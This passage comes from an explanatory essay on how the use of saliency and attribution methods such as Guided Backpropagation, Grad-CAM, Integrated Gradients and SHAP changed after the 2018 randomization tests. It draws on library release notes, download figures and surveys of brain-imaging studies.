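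This comes closer to a stated reason than anything in Captum's release notes, but Miglani and colleagues treat gradient-based methods as one group, without separating those that passed the tests from those that failed. They also kept gradient-based methods for language models, giving Integrated Gradients as the example, and version 0.8.0 added two more. Their other reasons for focusing on methods that alter the input were that Ecco and inseq, two text libraries built on Captum, already concentrated on gradient-based methods, and that altering the input lets users score whole phrases instead of single tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads.

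### Guided Backpropagation in other libraries

Like Captum, the explanation library for Huawei's machine-learning framework, MindSpore, offers methods that failed the tests, namely Guided Backpropagation and Deconvnet. Its copyright notice is dated 2020 and 2021, so its developers published code for these methods after the tests.

The *Guided Backpropagation* page in the documentation for Xplique, another explanation library, describes the method as one of the first attribution methods and compares it to the gradient with a filter added. Facebook's TorchRay also includes the method, with only a few lines of code for the backward pass at a ReLU. A method this short takes little effort to keep, so its presence in a library is weak evidence that many people want it.

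Software can also change a method while keeping its name. Safety's *tf explain*, a copy of the release notes for a library that works with Google's TensorFlow framework, records a correction to the gradient method. The library had been differentiating the softmax output, which is the predicted probability, instead of the raw class score. With $p_c$ for the probability of class $c$, the derivative of the softmax output is

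$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x}=p_c\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}-\sum_k p_k\frac{\partial S_k}{\partial x}\right)$$

The sum brings in the gradients of all the other classes. If a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 and "dog" 0.01, the formula gives 0.0099 times the difference between the cat gradient and the dog gradient. The small factor disappears when software rescales the map, but the dog gradient still affects the pattern. Before the correction, someone who chose the gradient in tf-explain because it had passed the tests was not computing the derivative of the class score.

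An earlier release of tf-explain began to scale the brightness of each map in a grid separately instead of using one scale for the whole grid. This makes faint maps easier to see, but it hides differences in the size of the scores between images. Sundararajan and Taly had pointed out in 2018 that this kind of rescaling can hide an effect of randomization.

### Stars and downloads

GitHub stars and download counts measure interest in a library as a whole. Someone may star Captum for its language-model tools or for Integrated Gradients and never run any of its code.

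Download counts have the same problem because Captum comes as a single package. Someone who wants only Integrated Gradients also downloads Guided Backpropagation, so the count doesn't depend on which method they use. Some people also install Captum only because Ecco or inseq depends on its attribution methods, so growing interest in explaining language models could raise Captum's downloads even if nobody used it on images.

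Counts of how often each method is called would be much better evidence. Captum's source file for Guided Backpropagation and Deconvnet imports a function named `log_usage`, so an organization that runs the library with logging turned on could perhaps collect such counts for its own users. Another option would be to search public code for calls to each method, but this would count benchmarks and student exercises together with real applications, and it would miss private code, including much of the work in hospitals and companies.

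## Which methods applied papers use, and the reasons they give

Reviews of published studies are a better measure of practice than library downloads, because the researchers in each study ran a method on a model they wanted to explain. The largest reviews cover brain imaging, and they suggest that interest in both Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient has declined there, even though the plain gradient had passed the randomization tests.

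### A survey of more than 300 brain-imaging papers

Rahman and colleagues (2023) surveyed more than 300 brain-imaging studies and ranked ten methods by how often the studies used them. The table also shows the trends they described and the results of the randomization tests.

| Rank | Method | Trend | Result in the randomization tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CAM, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Guided Grad-CAM | None described | Grad-CAM passed, Guided Grad-CAM failed |
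| 2 | SHAP | Steep rise | Not in the 2018 tests |
| 3 | Integrated Gradients | Steep rise | No clear verdict |
| 4 | LRP | Rise | Depends on the rule |
| 5 | Occlusion | None described | Not in the 2018 tests |
| 6 | Guided Backpropagation | Decline | Failed |
| 7 | LIME | None described | Not in the 2018 tests |
| 8 | Gradient | Decline | Passed |
| 9 | DeepLIFT | None described | Passed in 2020 |
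| 10 | SmoothGrad | None described | Did well |

SHAP uses Shapley values to divide a prediction among the features. LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs for altered copies of one input.

The ranking gives only the order, so it doesn't show how far Guided Backpropagation was behind occlusion. Like a citation total, it also combines papers from different years, so it can hide a recent decline.

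The top-ranked group of four methods includes Guided Grad-CAM, which failed. If a lab had switched from Guided Backpropagation to Guided Grad-CAM in 2020, the ranking would show one fewer user for a method that failed and one more for the group led by a method that passed, even though both of the lab's methods failed. The ranking also combines all LRP rules into a single entry, although the epsilon rule did fairly well in the cascade and the z-plus rule failed.

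Rahman and colleagues point out that studies often included a method only as an experimental baseline, so not every use in the count was an attempt to learn something about the brain. They also found that researchers treated the signs of the scores differently and had no agreed way to normalize the maps. Two studies counted as using Integrated Gradients may therefore have produced quite different maps. The 2018 dispute about that method was largely about the signs of its scores.

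The same three researchers later published a larger survey, *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* (Rahman, Calhoun and Plis, 2026), which reviewed about 409 brain-imaging studies from 2017 to 2025. They searched Google Scholar and PubMed for phrases such as "interpretability in neuroimaging", added papers they found by hand, and checked titles, abstracts and full texts. None of the phrases they list names an attribution method, so the search itself shouldn't have favored Grad-CAM. It could have missed studies that included a saliency map but weren't described as explainable or interpretable.

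They name Grad-CAM and its variants, SHAP, Integrated Gradients, LRP, occlusion and Guided Backpropagation as the predominant methods, the same top six as in 2023 and in the same order. If the order again reflects frequency, Guided Backpropagation was still the sixth most common method in a collection that extends to seven years after the tests.

### Reviews with exact counts

Smaller reviews include numbers. As background to their 2025 benchmark, Siegel and colleagues counted the methods used in the brain-imaging studies covered by two medical imaging reviews, van der Velden and colleagues (2022) and Nazir and colleagues (2023). Bhati, Nahata and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, searched five databases and selected 32 studies of three-dimensional scans from January 2018 to May 2026, just over half of which used MRI.

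| Method | Van der Velden and colleagues, brain imaging | Nazir and colleagues, brain imaging | Bhati and colleagues, 3D scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM and related CAM methods | 23 | 9 | 21 |
| LRP | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Gradient | 3 | 0 | 4, together with Integrated Gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | 0 | 0 | 4, together with the gradient |
| SHAP | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 2 | 1 | No category of its own |
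| Occlusion | 2 | 1 | No category of its own |
| SmoothGrad | 0 | 1 | No category of its own |
| Deconvnet | 1 | 0 | No category of its own |
| Other | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 42 | 22 | 34 |

(The first column lists the gradient as "backpropagation", which presumably means the plain derivative. The total for the 3D scans exceeds 32 because a study could count in more than one category.)

In all three columns, Grad-CAM and its relatives are by far the most used methods, followed by LRP. Guided Backpropagation accounts for about 5 percent of uses in each of the two brain-imaging columns. One more paper would have roughly doubled its share in the second, so these counts are much too small to reveal a trend.

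The columns also show how much a ranking depends on which papers a reviewer collects. Integrated Gradients ranked third in the 2023 survey but doesn't appear in the counts from van der Velden and colleagues or Nazir and colleagues. Its late rise may explain some of the difference. The choice of papers probably explains some too, since Rahman and colleagues complain in their 2026 survey that another recent review of the field covered no papers using Integrated Gradients or SHAP.

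Bhati and colleagues also searched for individual methods by name, giving Grad-CAM, LRP, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and LIME as examples. If they didn't search for Guided Backpropagation by name, they would have been more likely to find studies that used its alternatives.

Reviewers also differ in what they count as a study and as a method. In *Explainable AI*, a review of research from 2005 to 2021, 42 percent of the papers were about applications in brain imaging, 37 percent introduced methods or concepts, and 21 percent were reviews and perspectives. Counting methods across all of these papers would mix methods in use with methods being proposed. Munroe, da Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, sorted 75 studies into ten categories. A count by category can hide a shift between two methods in the same category.

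The most common method differs across medical fields. *Med-CAM* (2026) cites a review of breast cancer detection in which SHAP was the most common. All these counts come from medicine, so they don't cover satellite images, factory inspection or self-driving cars. The 2026 audit of vision transformers covered more than one field, but it included only papers that used Grad-CAM or a closely related method, so it can't measure how often researchers chose something else.

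### Whether the trends point to the tests

Any change the tests caused should have come after October 2018. The 2026 survey starts in 2017, so it covers less than two years before the tests, and the review of 3D scans covers only nine months before them. Bhati and colleagues found few studies of any kind from before 2021. This is too little evidence to tell whether the use of Guided Backpropagation was already declining before the tests, or whether the method was ever widely used in this field.

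Applied papers' choice of methods only partly followed the test results. Grad-CAM, which passed, was the most used method, and use of Guided Backpropagation, which failed, declined. But use of the gradient also declined, even though it passed. Use of Integrated Gradients rose steeply after a mixed result, and LRP kept gaining users although several of its rules had failed by 2020.

SmoothGrad came last of the ten methods, which suggests that noise may not be why researchers gave up the gradient, even if the tests are why they gave up Guided Backpropagation. SmoothGrad reduces the noise and needs no change to the network, so many of the people who disliked the noise would probably have moved to it.

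Guided Backpropagation's decline in brain research is a good reason to think that criticism like the randomization tests mattered. The method has qualities that brain researchers value. Its maps are detailed, and Rahman and colleagues report that it can pick out uniform regions such as the hippocampus, though not irregular ones such as the folds of the cortex. Because the field mostly judges maps by eye, the method would probably not have lost ground without outside criticism. The randomization tests are the best-known criticism, but they repeated and extended earlier ones.

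The researchers who linked the decline to the tests have since become more skeptical of the tests. In the 2026 survey, Rahman and colleagues warn that model randomization tests are unreliable. They repeat Binder and colleagues' argument that the cascade and faithfulness tests rank methods very differently, and they accept randomization only as a quick check. They add that studies have reached contradictory conclusions about Guided Backpropagation, and they want new evaluations on brain scans rather than relying fully on the old results.

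This goes further than the argument supports, since the case against Guided Backpropagation doesn't depend on a ranking. The newer survey itself mentions a benchmark with artificial brain lesions in which Guided Backpropagation and Deconvnet performed poorly. Still, the change of opinion makes it harder to treat the 2023 survey as evidence that the tests caused the decline. That survey interpreted a trend without asking the researchers who had stopped using the method.

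### The reasons authors give

Applied papers rarely give a technical reason for their choice of method. Among the studies in the 2026 survey, Rahman and colleagues found none that focused on justifying its method with axioms such as completeness. This weakens their earlier suggestion that Integrated Gradients and SHAP had gained users because of their strong theoretical foundations. Some researchers may have found the theory attractive without writing about it. But according to the survey, brain-imaging researchers often choose a method without considering its known weaknesses.

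Authors can know about the tests and still give a different reason for choosing a method. In its section on that choice, *Towards a Novel Measure of User Trust in XAI Systems* (2024) mentions the tests by Adebayo and colleagues as a way to avoid the problems of attribution methods as far as possible. It then cites a review that found Grad-CAM to be the most common choice for medical images. It acknowledges that enlarging Grad-CAM's coarse map can shift it away from the real cause of a prediction, but notes that people still use Grad-CAM more than any other method. Grad-CAM had passed the tests, but so had the gradient, so of these two reasons only popularity singles out Grad-CAM.

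Reviewers usually attribute Grad-CAM's lead to its convenience. According to Bhati and colleagues, it became dominant for 3D scans between 2021 and 2023 because it was simple to implement and worked with existing convolutional networks. They also mention broad software support. A table in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a set of recommendations for researchers studying tissue images, describes Grad-CAM as widely supported, usable with many network designs, and able to produce intuitive, class-specific maps. It lists the advantages of Integrated Gradients as its axioms, its lower noise and its common use as a reference for faithfulness.

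These are reviewers' explanations, and the researchers who chose Grad-CAM may have had other reasons. But convenience would explain why they accept a serious drawback. Suppose a scan has 128 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) along each side, and the network halves the resolution four times. The last feature maps then have

$$\frac{128}{2^4}=8$$

cells along each side. Each cell covers $16^3=4{,}096$ voxels, or about 4.1 cubic centimeters if a voxel is one millimeter wide. Bhati and colleagues point out that a map this coarse can hide small lesions, such as those in multiple sclerosis. Someone who chose a method mainly for its precision would not start with Grad-CAM.

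Only four of the 32 studies of 3D scans measured the quality of their explanations. Two of these tracked the model's output while altering the highest-scoring voxels, one compared maps with reference regions, and one checked whether the scores added up to the class score. None of the measures Bhati and colleagues describe for these studies compares a trained network with a random one. The other 28 studies relied mainly on visual inspection or a comparison with known anatomy, or reported no separate evaluation. Rahman and colleagues had already written in 2023 that researchers usually defended their maps with intuition, hypotheses and earlier findings, a kind of check that Adebayo and colleagues had warned about.

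### Papers that still use Guided Backpropagation

Some recent papers still use Guided Backpropagation, and one of them defends the choice. *Soft-CAM* (2025) introduces networks for medical images that produce their own explanations, and compares them with Grad-CAM, two related methods, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. It justifies the last two by citing studies from 2022 and 2024 in which both consistently performed well on retinal images. For Grad-CAM, it cites good results on chest X-rays.

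This is a reasonable way to choose a baseline, because a new method should have to beat the strongest competitors in its own field. It also shows why a general test may have little effect on specialists. Someone who works with retinal images can easily give more weight to two good results on those images than to a bad result on a photo of a bird. Whether that is justified depends on how the earlier studies measured performance. If they checked whether the maps found visible lesions, a method that highlights edges and texture could do well without showing what the upper layers contributed.

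Siegel and colleagues also ran Guided Backpropagation in 2025, both in their benchmark and on a real research question, the comparison of 142 multiple sclerosis patients with matched healthy people. In that comparison, LRP and SmoothGrad gave opposite results for the ventricles. Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM agreed with LRP, while DeepLIFT and gradient times input agreed with SmoothGrad.

A study that used only one of these methods would have reported one of two opposite conclusions. Knowing the test results would not have prevented this, because Grad-CAM had passed the tests and still agreed with Guided Backpropagation, which had failed them. Krishna and colleagues called such conflicts "the disagreement problem" in a 2022 paper that Rahman and colleagues cite. Comparing several methods reveals the conflict, but Rahman and colleagues no longer recommend looking for features that several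 methods identify. They argue in 2026 that the methods examine different aspects of a model, so combining them too early could add to the confusion.

Siegel and colleagues write that researchers are increasingly applying Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM and LRP to brain scans. They cite two studies from 2019 and one from 2025 for all three methods together, which is weak evidence for Guided Backpropagation alone. Their statement could still be true despite the decline reported in 2023, because a method can appear in more papers each year while its share of a fast-growing field shrinks.

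### Other explanations for the ranking

Ready-made code helps explain Grad-CAM's success. M3D-CAM, one of the early contributions in the review of 3D scans, is a software package that draws Grad-CAM-style maps for three-dimensional networks. A medical researcher could use it without first working out how to extend Grad-CAM from photos to scans.

Code availability is a poor explanation for the decline of Guided Backpropagation, though, because that method is just as easy to get. Siegel and colleagues took all eight methods from three public libraries: Captum for Guided Backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT and gradient times input; Zennit for LRP, SmoothGrad and a related method; and a third library for Grad-CAM. They ran SmoothGrad with its default settings, so lack of code doesn't explain its low rank either.

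Another possible cause is that Grad-CAM's maps depend on the class being explained, which Selvaraju and colleagues had advertised in 2016, two years before the tests. Someone who uses Guided Backpropagation to explain two possible diagnoses for the same image and gets nearly the same map for both may drop the method without having heard of the randomization tests.

This reason would matter most in fields where one image can have many labels. It is less convincing for brain imaging, where a network often only separates patients from healthy people or predicts a single number such as age. With one output, there is no second class whose map could look too similar. This reason also can't explain why use of the gradient declined, because gradient maps do differ between classes.

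The growth of SHAP may have changed the ranking without anyone giving up an older method. SHAP treats the features as players who earn the prediction together. Let $\Omega$ be the set of features and $v(S)$ the value of the prediction when only the features in $S$ are available. The score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq\Omega\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|\Omega|-|S|-1)!}{|\Omega|!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big)$$

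A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the model's output when that feature is added, taken over every order in which the features can be added. Suppose a model predicts the risk of dementia from age and the volume of the hippocampus. The risk is 0.1 with neither feature, 0.3 with age alone, 0.4 with volume alone and 0.8 with both. Volume raises the risk by 0.3 if it is added first and by 0.5 if it is added second, so its score is 0.4. Age raises it by 0.2 or 0.4, so its score is 0.3. The two scores add up to 0.7, the full rise from 0.1 to 0.8.

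Twenty features have about a million subsets, which a computer can handle. A scan with 128 voxels along each side has about two million voxels, and each voxel doubles the number of subsets. Researchers therefore can't compute exact scores for single voxels and have to approximate them or group the voxels into patches or anatomical regions.

SHAP thus fits tables of measurements better than whole scans. *Med-CAM* describes it as particularly suited to analyzing individual features and biomarkers in predictions of survival and risk. Imaging studies often use such tables, too. *Interpretable machine learning for dementia* reviews 92 studies, 77 of them imaging studies, and has a separate category for imaging studies whose models received measures such as cortical thickness or volume instead of images. This may be why SHAP came second in the broad 2023 survey but appeared in only two of the 32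 studies of 3D scans, which had to produce a spatial map.

If SHAP's new users mostly work with tables, few of them would have used Guided Backpropagation anyway. For example, if 10 of 100 studies use Guided Backpropagation on scans and another 50 studies then apply SHAP to tables, the share of Guided Backpropagation falls from 10 to under 7 percent, although nobody has stopped using it. The gradient's share would fall in the same way, as it did in the survey. There would be no reason to expect that fall if the tests or a change in network design were the cause.

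In networks without ReLUs, Guided Backpropagation just returns the gradient. The move to such networks is a strong rival explanation for the method's decline in recent benchmarks on photos, but probably a weak one for its decline in brain imaging, where researchers have been slower to switch. Siegel and colleagues chose a three-dimensional ResNet-50 for their 2025 study because ResNets are among the most common networks in the field, and they repeated the main analysis on a DenseNet. Both designs use ReLUs, and Guided Backpropagation ran on them without special treatment. Rahman and colleagues had already reported the method's decline in 2023, when most brain researchers who wanted to use it probably still could.
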